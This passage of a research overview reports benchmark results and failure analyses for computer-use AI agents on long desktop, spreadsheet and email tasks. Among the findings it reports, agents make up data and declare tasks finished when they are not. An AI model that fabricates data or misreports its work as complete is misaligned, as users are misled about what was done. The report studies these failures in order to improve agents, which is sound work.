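|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model completes a smaller share of long tasks than short ones, but the decline doesn't match simple compounding. Judging by the middle of each range, tasks in the third group take about five times as long as those in the first. If GPT-5.5's success rate had compounded over that time, it would have fallen from 24.0% to about 0.1% (0.24 to the fifth power). It fell only to 16.7%, then dropped sharply on tasks longer than those in the third group.

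The groups are small, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. GPT-5.5's 24.0% represents six completed tasks and its 4.8% only one. A model that completed 13% of tasks regardless of length would still have about a 9% chance of completing none of the 17 longest. All four models completed none of those 17, which is less likely to be chance, but the tasks may share something other than length that makes them hard.

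These models are no longer the best. Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* page still says that the top agents complete almost none of the longest tasks, but it gives no breakdown by length for newer models. Claude Opus 5's best listed result is 44.33% of all tasks, well above what any model in the table achieved even on the shortest ones, so newer agents must be much better on at least some lengths. This doesn't show whether they can complete any of the longest tasks, because a model could fail all 17 and still reach 84% overall.

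Agents also seem to do worse on longer tasks in MyPCBench. When Hu and colleagues gave six agents three attempts at each task, the average completion rate was 53.6% for tasks that mainly involve looking something up and 28.3% for tasks designed to be long.

### Tasks that are easy for people

Length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. XLANG Lab counted a task as hard for agents if five models had an average partial score below 30% on it. By this measure, 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard, compared with 57.4% of those that take between half an hour and two hours and 44.4% of shorter ones.

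Only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy for agents, but this figure depends on the choice of models as well as on what the tasks require. Two of the five models had partial scores of only about 22% on the whole benchmark, so few tasks of any length could average above 70%. With only stronger models, more of the short tasks would probably count as easy.

In earlier research on software engineering, agents' success depended mainly on how long a task takes a person. XLANG Lab found that this link is weaker for computer use, although agents still take more steps on tasks that take people longer.

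### How mistakes stay hidden

CUA-Recovery examines when a run went wrong and whether the agent could have recovered, which a final score doesn't show. To build it, Hu and colleagues worked out the correct value at every stage of a set of MyPCBench tasks, then linked tasks so that the result of one became an input to the next. An agent might then have to find a number that the original instruction had supplied, so a mistake in the first task could spread to the second.

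GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and three smaller open models attempted the workflows. Ten graduate students in AI labelled the 619 failed runs collected for the test. In each run, they marked the root cause (the earliest uncorrected action that made it fail) and the first step where the error became evident.

In one run, the agent EvoCUA-32B read a document listing ten award categories but counted nine, so it ordered nine trophies. The shop accepted the order because nine is a valid number of trophies.

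The table shows the types of root cause.

| Type | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | Action had no useful effect (12.6%), agent misjudged its progress (9.7%), misjudged the computer's state (8.0%) or misread a detail (5.8%) |
| Termination | 23.5% | Agent ran out of steps (12.7%) or declared completion too early (10.8%) |
| Planning | 21.2% | Agent made up data (9.1%), used the wrong records or date range (8.1%) or misunderstood the goal (3.9%) |
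| Execution | 19.1% | Agent chose the wrong control (7.3%), missed its target (6.0%) or entered the wrong text or setting (5.8%) |

Planning and perception together account for 57.3% of the root causes. "Perception" here includes repeating a useless action and wrongly believing that part of the task is finished. Misreading a detail, like the number of awards, accounts for only 5.8%, and missing the target for 6.0%. Most of these agents' failures therefore came from wrong decisions and wrong beliefs about their own work.

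The errors became evident a median of 17 steps after the root cause, and 78.1% of them at least three steps after it. In one case, a user asked for his usual order from the restaurant Sweetgreen. Kimi K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became evident only at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished.

In 60.0% of the runs where the error became evident at all, it did so only at the final step. The median delay of 17 steps therefore partly reflects how much of the run was left when the agent made its mistake. In most of these runs, nothing would have alerted the agent before the final step, so it would have had to go back and check its earlier work without being prompted.

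### Taking over a failing run

In the restarts described earlier, Hu and colleagues had each agent continue its own failed runs, starting either right after the root cause or 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later, which gave 2,250 test cases. They first repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each case contained exactly one root cause. The agent received the earlier history as if it were its own, with no warning that anything was wrong.

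An AI judge then read the first few pieces of the agent's reasoning to see whether the agent had noticed a problem in the earlier work. In the table, the first number is the share of cases in which the agent noticed a problem, and the second is the share in which it completed the task in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | 0 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
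| GPT-5.5 | 20.1% / 20.1% | 26.7% / 24.3% | 32.3% / 20.9% | 28.6% / 20.1% | 16.2% / 25.5% | 21.0% / 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% / 0% | 44.0% / 0% | 39.1% / 4.5% | 22.7% / 5.3% | 18.8% / 7.7% | 27.3% / 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9% / 11.6% | 7.8% / 8.6% | 10.0% / 7.4% | 11.1% / 11.8% | 18.5% / 23.1% | 15.0% / 9.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7% / 6.4% | 28.3% / 6.1% | 30.3% / 4.4% | 30.4% / 3.7% | 32.7% / 4.6% | 21.8% / 2.3% |
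| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.8% / 1.2% | 21.4% / 0% | 23.9% / 0% | 18.5% / 0% | 14.3% / 0% | 15.6% / 0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1% / 0.9% | 20.4% / 0% | 22.4% / 0% | 14.1% / 0% | 19.0% / 0% | 19.4% / 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the error most often, reaching a rate of 44.0% five steps after the root cause, but it completed none of the tasks. A different agent had the highest recovery rate.

An agent that is good at completing tasks also isn't necessarily good at noticing its mistakes. Kimi K3 completed 66.9% of the MyPCBench tasks when given three attempts from a clean start, while OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1%. But OpenCUA-72B noticed errors more often at every starting point.

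Noticing a mistake helped only a little. Averaged across the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognized the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified the problem but left the wrong data in place or repaired only some of its effects. Both averages are higher than the three-attempt results in the table allow, so Hu and colleagues probably graded success differently in this analysis. The small gap between the averages is therefore more informative than the averages themselves.

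Results show no steady trend as the starting point moves further from the mistake. Between 20 and 25 steps, where completion fell, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 noticed more errors. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the consequences becoming easier to see. That is plausible, but the samples are very small for the strongest agents. GPT-5.5 had 69 cases across all six starting points and Opus 4.8 had 139, while the three smaller models had 1,867 combined.

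These results aren't a fair way to rank the agents, because each agent continued its own failed runs. A strong agent's failed runs were probably on harder tasks, which it might have failed again even from a clean start. The rates at which agents noticed their mistakes are probably also too low, because the judge read only the start of each agent's reasoning and could have missed an agent that noticed the mistake later or fixed it without mentioning it.

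### Stopping too early

Agents often submit incorrect or incomplete work. XLANG Lab labelled a run a premature stop if the agent stopped or declared completion while important work remained, something was still uncertain, or it had not checked the result well enough. Premature stops made up 75.0% of MiniMax M3's runs, 77.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 79.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 83.3% of GPT-5.5's.

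Other researchers found much lower rates. In CUA-Recovery, declaring the task complete too early was the root cause of only 10.8% of failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged that the agent had actually failed in 122 of them, and attributed only eight of those failures to stopping too early.

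The results differ mainly because XLANG Lab recorded whether a premature stop happened at all, while the other two groups looked for the earliest decisive error. If an agent miscounts the awards and later declares the task done without recounting, it has stopped prematurely by XLANG Lab's definition, but the root cause is the miscount. XLANG Lab's label also covers insufficient checking, so it fits almost any agent that submits wrong work. GPT-5.5 failed 94 of the 108 tasks, and 90 of its runs have the label.

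Together, the three studies suggest that when an agent stops too early, it has usually already made a mistake and missed its last chance to catch it. In a minority of failures, stopping too early is the only problem, because everything the agent did was correct but it left something out.

Agents can also keep working but ignore feedback. Dong and colleagues attributed 36 of the 122 genuine failures to agents that had a workable plan but kept repeating an action that changed nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". Such repetition was the most common cause of failure in their sample, although their two AI judges agreed only moderately on why runs had failed.

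### Why agents do not check

Agents spend some effort on checking. XLANG Lab divided runs into five-step windows and classified what the agent was doing in each. Verification took 9.8% of the activity, about as much as carrying out the task (10.1%). Recovering from errors and repairing them together took less than 7% for every model. For Opus 4.7, they took about 5%, or roughly 16 steps of its average run without batching.

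Depending on the model, 84% to 95% of runs ended with a result that looked plausible but didn't exactly meet the requirements, so the agents had mistakes to repair. A low share still isn't necessarily a problem, because a repair may take only a few steps.

One explanation is that agents check whether an action worked but not whether it was the right one. After typing "9" into the quantity field, an agent can confirm that the field shows 9, but to find the miscount it has to reopen the document and count again. In the expense claim described earlier, the agent compared the receipts with the bank charges, then submitted the form without noticing the wrong location or the missing images.

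Agents also hold on to their early decisions. One OSWorld 2.0 task is to fill in a purchase order while new chat messages change the budget and the approved supplier. XLANG Lab found that once a decision was part of an agent's plan, the agent often didn't fully correct it in response to later evidence. In her talk on *OSWORLD 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan said that agents tend not to go back over earlier steps even when something looks wrong.

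Sometimes the screen shows that an action failed, but the agent misinterprets what it sees. In one CUA-Recovery run, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. The terminal showed an empty prompt, but the agent concluded that the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it ran out of steps.

Training may be part of the reason. Hu and colleagues point out that most training data for these agents consists of flawless runs, from which a model can't learn to repair anything. The mistakes that do appear in the data are mostly simple and immediately visible. Hu and colleagues labelled samples from two collections that include mistakes and estimated that errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong thing, made up 84.3% of the root causes in one and 71.2% in the other, compared with 19.1% in their own failed runs. A model trained on such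 data would mostly learn to fix a misclick one step later and would learn less about fixing a wrong assumption 17 steps later.

### Prompts, separate checkers and training

Telling an agent to check its work, the simplest remedy, is clearly not enough. In CUA-Recovery, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had standing instructions to examine the result of every step before continuing, and Kimi K3, EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B had instructions not to stop until they had verified the output. All five still missed most of the errors. The instructions may have helped somewhat, but we can't tell because Hu and colleagues didn't run the same agents without them.

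The wording of the instruction might matter too. Checking after every step can catch a click that had no effect, but it would miss the miscounted trophies. Telling the agent to compare each final value with its source before submitting would be more likely to catch the miscount, though it would take extra steps.

A separate checker is another option. Dong and colleagues propose a program that would flag repeated actions when the screen doesn't change, without using an AI model. It could have caught the 96 waits and the 27 clicks. They haven't tested it, and they note that it would need care to avoid false alarms when a page is slow to load. It also couldn't catch a mistake that leaves everything looking normal.

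A second AI model could review the work for such mistakes before the agent finishes. The AI judge that graded tasks in CUA-Recovery gives some idea of how well this might work. On 80 tasks that people also graded, the judge never passed a task that the human graders failed, but it rejected five of the 20 they passed. A checker with the same error rates would send the agent back to a quarter of the tasks it had completed correctly, and the agent might then break something. A checker in everyday use would probably do worse, because the judge had a written list of requirements for each task and an ordinary user provides only the instruction.

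Training on recoveries is supported by the most direct evidence. Hu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B continue from failed runs with a hint about which step was wrong. If it still failed, they gave more detailed hints, and if it never succeeded, they had a stronger model try. They kept only the continuations that completed the task, removed the hints, and trained Qwen3.5-35B on the resulting 8,577 examples. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows.

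| Training | Errors noticed | Partial score after takeover | Completed after takeover | MyPCBench from the start | Odysseys from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The last three columns show completion in at least one of three attempts. Odysseys is a set of live-website tasks that were not used in training. Training on recoveries helped more than training on successful runs on every measure, including tasks that the model began from a clean start. This suggests that many ordinary runs fail because the agent can't recover from its own mistakes. But Qwen3.5-35B is a small model that started with very low scores, and a leading model may have less to gain.

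The trained model could also complete some of a stronger agent's failed runs. When it took over from Kimi K3 right after the root cause, it completed 16.6% of these runs, compared with 11.6% for Kimi K3 itself. This advantage had disappeared by 15 steps after the root cause. On Qwen3.5-35B's own failed runs, when the error was 20 or 25 steps back, training roughly doubled how often the model noticed it, but the model still completed none of the tasks.

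## Spreadsheet tasks

Spreadsheet tasks combine most of the problems described so far. The work takes many steps, much of the information is out of view, and a wrong number usually looks much like a right one, so an agent gets little sign that it has made a mistake.

### Why spreadsheets are hard for agents

Most of a workbook is off screen. At the default row height, a full-HD screen shows about 50 rows of one Calc sheet, while a business workbook may have 20 sheets. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll and switch sheets to see the rest. Each scroll or switch uses a step and may push an older screenshot out of the agent's history.

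A cell normally shows its value and hides its formula. A cell that displays 57,600 may contain that number, a sum of the cells above it or a link to another sheet. To find out which, the agent has to select the cell and read the formula bar. Calc can show every formula at once, but then it hides the values.

Many workbooks contain tables that look alike. A budget may have a sheet for each month with the same headings in the same cells, so the March sheet differs from the April sheet only in its numbers and the highlighted tab. An agent can therefore enter the right figures in the wrong month's sheet.

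Errors spread because formulas refer to other cells, often on sheets the agent isn't looking at. Copying a formula can also change what it calculates. Suppose cell H1 holds a tax rate of 20% and E3 contains =D3*(1+H1). When the agent fills this formula down one row, the program shifts both references, so E4 becomes =D4*(1+H2). If H2 is empty, the program treats it as zero, and E4 shows the amount without tax and without an error message. The agent should have written $H$1 in E3, because that reference stays fixed when copied.

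A wrong paste may leave no visible trace either. In Excel, pasting a block over filled cells replaces their contents without a warning. The agent can undo the paste while the workbook is open, but once it saves and closes the file, the old values are gone unless someone has a backup.

### A formula filled one row short

Suppose the budget sheet lists twelve invoices in rows 3 to 14, with Dana's in row 14. Column D has the amounts before tax, and the agent has to fill column E with the amounts including 20% tax. Cell E15 adds up E3 to E14, and a summary sheet subtracts that total from a budget of 60,000. The agent fills the formula down only to row 13, one row short.

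| | Before tax | With tax, filled correctly | With tax, one row short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 3–13, eleven other invoices | 43,820 | 52,584 | 52,584 |
| Row 14, Dana's invoice | 4,180 | 5,016 | empty |
| Row 15, total | 48,000 | 57,600 | 52,584 |
| Summary sheet, budget left | | 2,400 | 7,416 |

The program counts the empty cell as zero, so the total is 9% too low but still plausible. The summary sheet shows three times as much money left as there really is, and an agent that checks only that sheet sees nothing odd.

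The agent would get the same wrong total if it filled all twelve rows but added up only E3 to E13. That mistake is harder to spot because no cell is empty. The agent could catch either mistake by checking that the total with tax is 1.2 times the total before tax, but it has to think of doing so.

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial spreadsheet work, reports a case in which a Claude agent had to add up a company's earnings over the previous four quarters but used ranges that were off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the final answers were still right. A grader that compared only the answers would have passed the workbook, even though its formulas could give wrong results as soon as someone entered new figures.

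### SpreadsheetBench 2

Earlier tests mostly consisted of small edits. Ma, Zhang and colleagues collected 912 questions from online Excel forums for *SpreadsheetBench*, and the best score on their website is 70.48%. Its successor, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), has 321 longer tasks from business and finance, in which agents fill in templates, complete financial models, find and repair errors, or make charts.

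Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours on the tasks, working from published company reports and similar sources. They built complete workbooks, then removed parts or inserted errors. The instructions for the debugging tasks don't give the location of the errors. Two other experts attempted each task to confirm that it had a single clear answer.

The agents worked through code and never saw the screen. In each of up to 50 turns, they could run commands, read a sheet's values and formulas through a text viewer, or submit the finished file. Misclicks and blurred digits therefore can't explain any of the failures, and formulas weren't hidden from the agents. The results show how hard the workbooks are without the difficulties of reading a screen, but not how much those difficulties would add.

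A program compares the finished workbook with a reference copy. An agent completes a task only if every cell matches, including the cells it should have left alone. The researchers also report what share of the cells that needed changing ended up with the right value. The table lists this share first, then the share of tasks completed.

| Task type | Tasks | Sheets per workbook | Cells to change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
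|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 1.2 | 66 | 92.0% / 52.6% | 83.8% / 35.1% | 86.1% / 28.9% |
| Financial models | 100 | 15.3 | 1,165 | 89.7% / 34.0% | 87.1% / 33.0% | 85.3% / 31.0% |
| Debugging | 100 | 21.1 | 657 | 50.4% / 12.0% | 39.1% / 8.0% | 41.9% / 7.0% |
| Charts | 24 | 1.7 | 88 | – / 62.5% | – / 45.8% | – / 41.7% |
| All | 321 | 11.8 | 594 | 77.2% / 34.9% | 69.9% / 26.8% | 70.9% / 23.7% |

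An AI judge grades the charts against a list of requirements. According to the website, a chart counts as correct if it meets more than 70% of them, but the paper describes the chart score as an average over requirements. The website's rule fits the numbers better, because every chart score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 24.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, completed 112 of the 321 tasks. On their website, Ma and colleagues describe 97 of the tasks as synthetic, which matches the number of template tasks. If the synthetic tasks are the template tasks, Opus completed 61 of the 224 tasks based on real business workbooks, or 27%.

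If the financial models Opus completed are counted as fully correct, it got about 84% of the cells right in the ones it failed. Such a workbook would look nearly finished. One wrong formula may account for most of the bad cells, since every cell that depends on it will be wrong too. The researchers acknowledge that exact matching can reject a solution equivalent to the reference, so some failures may also be unfair.

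Four commercial products, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, did no better than the models in this set-up. People ran them by hand on 30 of the harder tasks, and the best product scored 15.4%. All these results are from early 2026, and newer models would probably score higher.

### Inspecting too little and changing the wrong cells

The researchers read a sample of Opus's failed runs, defined six types of failure and had Claude Code assign each failed run to one of them.

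| Type of failure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Insufficient inspection | The agent edits before exploring enough of the workbook and misses something important |
| Wrong target selection | The agent knows what to do but does it to the wrong cells or sheets |
| Task misunderstanding | The agent pursues the wrong goal |
| Turn limit exceeded | The agent runs out of turns |
| Format or output error | The values are right but the format is wrong, or the file is not valid |
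| Other | Anything else |

Most spreadsheet failures come from insufficient inspection or selecting the wrong target. Running out of turns is a separate failure type, so most of these failures happened while the agent still had turns left.

More inspection alone might not help much. Opus spent over 60% of its run inspecting the workbook on debugging tasks, yet it did worst on them. The workbooks average 21 sheets, so it can inspect a great deal and still miss the formula that matters.

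The labels are also debatable. In one run, Opus had to find double-counted amounts in a 13-sheet model of the car-repair company Monro. It spent 17 turns inspecting and correctly identified three errors, but repaired only two. The third listed the same lease debt as both a short-term and a long-term liability, and Opus left it alone because it seemed less certain. *SpreadsheetBench 2* classes this as insufficient inspection, but Opus failed because it decided not to fix an error it had already found, with more than 30 turns left.

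In another run, Opus damaged a workbook while trying to improve it. The task was to correct the font colours in a model of the software company Atlassian, where blue marks typed-in values and black marks formulas. Opus began correcting formulas instead. In one cell that needed only a blue font, it changed −0.3 to 0.3. It got none of the required changes right.

Agents also struggle with errors that are easy to see. A cell shows #REF! when its formula refers to something that no longer exists. On debugging tasks with error messages like this, Opus restored only 18.4% of the affected cells, compared with 86.6% when the error was a reversed sign. *SpreadsheetBench 2* attributes this to long chains of references between sheets, since the cell that shows the message may be far from the one that caused it. Opus restored 27.3% of cells when an average was taken over the wrong range, the error closest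 to the Dana example.

Fixing one error often left others in place. MiniMax M2.5, the weakest model, hit errors such as crashed scripts in most of its runs. Of the template tasks where this happened, it fixed at least one error in 72% but completed only 7%. Opus hit fewer errors and usually recovered fully after fixing one. Of the financial modeling tasks where it hit errors, it fixed at least one in 50% and completed 45%.

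### Repetitive data entry

Much spreadsheet work is simple but repetitive, such as entering the date, amount and category from each of 30 receipts. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Barretto and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with tasks such as expense reports, student grades and insurance claims. Unlike SpreadsheetBench 2, it tests computer-use agents on an OSWorld-style desktop.

The table shows the shares of fields filled in correctly, items (such as one receipt) completed, and whole tasks completed. Pro-tier tasks take people more steps than Lite-tier tasks.

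| Agent | Tier | Fields | Items | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Lite | 70.1% | 54.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Pro | 66.5% | 47.9% | 6.8% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | Lite | 36.1% | 26.3% | 5.6% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | Pro | 30.4% | 20.6% | 0% |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | Lite | 34.1% | 20.6% | 1.1% |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | Pro | 29.7% | 12.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 completed about half of the items but only 11.5% of the tasks overall, while people completed 82.6%. The drop from Lite to Pro is much larger for whole tasks than for items, as we would expect if mistakes compound.

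The tiers don't isolate the effect of item count, because Pro tasks can be longer for other reasons. As a rough guide, the earlier compounding formula implies that an agent that gets 90% of receipts right would complete 59% of tasks with 5 receipts, 21% with 15 and 4% with 30. An earlier version of the benchmark had expense tasks of these three sizes, but Wu and colleagues tested agents only on the five-receipt tasks, because those were already hard enough.

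In those earlier tests, Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 correctly entered 12.5% of the receipts in spreadsheets and 5% on an expense website. With a short demonstration by a person, it reached 25% in spreadsheets and 37.5% on the website. These percentages are rough because each setting had 40 receipts. The agent completed no whole task in either setting, with or without the demonstration.

Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in spreadsheets to the need for exact actions. A mistake on a web form usually affects one field, but a single command in the wrong mode can wipe out neighbouring cells in a spreadsheet. For example, typing replaces the contents of a selected cell, but adds to them if the cell is open for editing. A demonstration can teach an agent the order of the work without making it more careful about such details, so one destructive edit can still ruin receipts it had already entered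 correctly.

The latest version of the study also tests a planner-worker design, which uses a new agent for each item and another for the final steps. With this design, the share of items completed by Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 fell from 25.3% to 16.0%, possibly because information was lost between agents. Giving the agent a more detailed demonstration instead raised the share to 41.2%.

### Unsaved and half-finished workbooks

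Some MyPCBench runs ended with a spreadsheet that the agent had opened but never saved. Until the agent saves, its entries exist only in the program's memory, and the file on disk doesn't change. The window may show a complete and correct table, so an agent looking at a screenshot has little reason to think anything is missing.

Agents also stop partway through a series. In one OS-Marathon run, GPT-5.4 had to enter information from five files into an insurance form and email the result, but it moved on to the email after entering only two. Wu and colleagues note that agents often don't work through items in a fixed order, such as the order of files in a folder, which makes it hard to tell what is left. An agent can also mistake a message such as "Invoice submitted successfully" for a sign that the whole task is finished.

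Agents can also easily miss work that comes after the last item. An expense workbook may need a summary by category once all the receipts are in, but the steps for entering each receipt give the agent no cue to add one. Wu and colleagues found that agents frequently skipped such closing steps.

An agent could guard against these omissions by counting the files at the start and comparing that count with the number of filled rows at the end. It would then have to close and reopen the workbook to confirm that the rows are in the saved file.

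### Building financial models from scratch

An agent can save a complete, numerically correct workbook that is still of little use. Yen and colleagues describe a run in which a Claude agent calculated a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows outside Excel and pasted in the results. The numbers were right, but the output cells contained no formulas, so the results would not update if a manager changed an assumption.

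*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build financial workbooks that other people can check and change. Each of the 101 tasks provides only data, assumptions, instructions and questions, and the agent has to design the financial model itself. The hardest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours.

To pass, an agent must answer every question correctly and meet nearly all of the 105 to 126 quality criteria that apply to the task, such as labelling units, keeping assumptions in one place and aligning numbers. Of all 129 criteria, a program grades 20, including the answers, and an AI judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol grades the rest. The rules allow a few violations in case the judge is wrong. Every agent receives a guide to the expected style but not the list of criteria.

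The best of more than 20 agents passed about 16% of the 101 tasks. Many agents built on weaker models or harnesses passed none. The pass rate is low partly because the style requirements are strict, but the calculations were often wrong too. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, agents got all the answers right less than 60% of the time.

One task is to forecast a company's income, assets and cash for each of 3,653 days, then estimate what the company is worth. Each calculation is fairly simple, but errors carry forward. Suppose a cost averages $100 a day over a seven-day week but arises only on weekdays. The agent has to enter $140 for each weekday to reach $700 a week. If it enters $100, the weekly cost is $500, and the cash balance is wrong on every later day.

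The valuation adds a circular calculation. The company's value depends on the rate used to discount future cash, which itself depends on the company's value. The agent has to guess a value and recalculate until the result matches the value it put in. If it guesses $60 million, gets $80 million and stops, the answer looks reasonable but is wrong. Only one agent answered all 130 questions about this model correctly, and its workbook failed the quality criteria.

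Not all the agents in these two studies are computer-use agents. In the earlier study, *MBABench*, some were coding agents and others were products built into chat or spreadsheet programs. Agents run in their developers' own products clearly outperformed those run in the researchers' harness, so the software around a model also affects the result.

AI judges can also miss spreadsheet errors. Yen and colleagues' judge, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with experts on 92% of 408 judgements about agents' work. When the researchers planted errors in correct workbooks, the judge caught all six involving wrong ranges but missed both involving fixed references, the kind of mistake in the H1 example.

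### Operating errors and gaps in financial knowledge

An agent can fail because it handles the workbook badly or because it doesn't know enough about finance. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the error would still have happened if an accountant had given the agent the correct definition of every figure. If so, it is an operating error; otherwise, it reflects a gap in knowledge.

In one SpreadsheetBench 2 task, Opus 4.6 had to fill in missing parts of a bank's financial model. It knew the accounting definitions it needed, such as book value per share being total equity divided by the number of shares, but its formulas pointed to the wrong rows. It got only 3 of 73 cells right. It also broke working formulas by filling in cells that had to stay empty.

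A run on a financial model of Procter & Gamble is a less clear case. Opus had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio and copied part of a neighbouring formula for a different ratio. That formula included short-term borrowing, while the reference solution counts only long-term borrowing, so the result was 0.46 instead of 0.23. SpreadsheetBench 2 classes this as choosing the wrong target, but a definition of the ratio would have prevented the error. Some analysts include short-term debt, so the answer was wrong for this workbook but not under every definition.

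When agents build spreadsheet models from scratch, operating errors seem to matter less. Poeltl and colleagues attribute most wrong numbers to misread instructions or poor professional judgement. One agent misread its instructions and paid a full monthly salary twice a month, an error that takes no knowledge of finance to avoid. Another compared gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it, a mistake an accountant would be more likely to notice.

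GPT-5.4 failed nearly nine in ten of the OS-Marathon tasks, which involve repetitive data entry. Lack of financial knowledge can explain very little of this failure rate, because copying a date and an amount from a receipt requires almost no accounting knowledge.

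## Email and message tasks

Email programs are easier to operate than spreadsheets. To send a message, an agent opens a blank one, fills in the address, subject and text, and clicks Send. Working out what the message should say is harder, because the facts may be in an old thread, an attachment or a message that hasn't arrived yet. An agent can correct a wrong cell before anyone opens the workbook, but it usually can't take back a message it has sent.

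### Filing mail and finding facts in it

Some email tasks only involve changing the mail program's settings or organizing the mailbox, for example by adding a filter or a folder. Most Thunderbird tasks in the original OSWorld are of this kind. The agent is told what to change and can usually see whether the change worked.

In OSWorld 2.0 and MyPCBench, the mailbox is more often a source of evidence, as it was in the expense claim. Jang and colleagues made many of MyPCBench's 2,398 emails match records in other applications, so an agent that answers a question about the Philadelphia trip using only the three emails about it may miss relevant information in those applications.

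Agents seem to be much better at filing mail than at using its contents. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 tasks involving email, calendars, contacts and to-do lists. The agents used functions for actions such as searching messages or creating events, so they never saw a screen. The table shows the share of tasks passed in some of the 16 categories.

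| Category | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folders | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Filters | 10 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Sending or changing messages | 15 | 73.3% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Reading messages | 39 | 35.9% | 38.5% | 23.1% |
| Calendar changes | 12 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Calendar lookups | 12 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Coordinating several steps | 17 | 17.6% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

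Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall pass rate, at only 33.5%, even though 99.7% of its 1,170 function calls ran without an error. It could make valid calls and still choose the wrong messages or leave the task unfinished. Its pass rate was 37.7% on tasks that involved one type of record, such as messages, and 16.7% on tasks that involved three.

The exact scores are not very reliable. Singh and colleagues found that 54 of the tasks needed functions the agents didn't have or named a user other than the mailbox's owner. Sonnet passed 26 of these 54 tasks (48.1%) but only 28.3% of the others. The graders may have accepted some answers that only sounded right, since an AI judge alone graded many of the 54.

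Other faults made the test unfairly hard. After an agent moved a message to a folder, the message still appeared in the inbox. In one run, Sonnet sorted the mail into three folders, listed the messages again, created the same three folders again and ran out of its 15 rounds. It may have concluded that its first attempt had failed.

Evidence is thinner for email than for spreadsheets. Two other recent evaluations include email among other services. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses 44 tasks on imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services, but only eight are purely about email. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) spreads 1,120 scenarios over a simulated phone with 12 apps. In both, as in EmailBench, agents worked through functions or commands, whereas OS-Marathon measures how agents do spreadsheet work on a screen.

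### Finding the right message

If a mail window shows 25 messages at a time, an agent would need 96 screens to look through the MyPCBench mailbox, so it has to search. EmailBench's mailbox has only 65 messages, which fit on three screens, so it is a poor test of searching a real mailbox.

A search can miss a relevant email even when the agent uses sensible search terms. Suppose the agent searches for "Dana invoice" and finds the original email, which gives a total of 4,180. Dana later sent a correction under the subject "Updated figures", with the new total of 4,310 in an attached PDF. If the program doesn't search inside attachments, the correction may not appear in the results, and nothing in the first email indicates that the agent should keep looking.

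An agent that finds both messages can still get the total wrong. Replies often quote earlier ones, so the old total may appear directly below the new one. The agent also can't tell from the dates alone whether the second invoice replaces the first, which would make the right number 4,310, or adds to it, which would make it 8,490.

However, contradictory sources don't seem to make tasks unusually hard. Partial scores on the *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks with such sources are about average, and all five models with published figures completed a larger share of these tasks than of the whole benchmark. Not all of the contradictions are between emails, so agents could still be worse at handling contradictory emails than these figures suggest.

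### Messages that arrive during the work

XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 can deliver new emails and chat messages while a task is running, so an agent that has already read every message may have to check again. A single message can change a lot, as in the purchase-order task mentioned earlier.

The user is an accountant who must decide which purchase requests meet the rules set by the manager, Sarah, and enter the approved ones in a workbook. The rules are in a team chat channel and cover budget limits, permitted suppliers, required details, dates and exceptions. Direct messages clarify particular requests. While the agent is reading these, notifications appear in the corner of the browser. In one, Sarah reverses her decision on a camera for the marketing team. In another, she raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved hardware supplier to CenTech Solutions.

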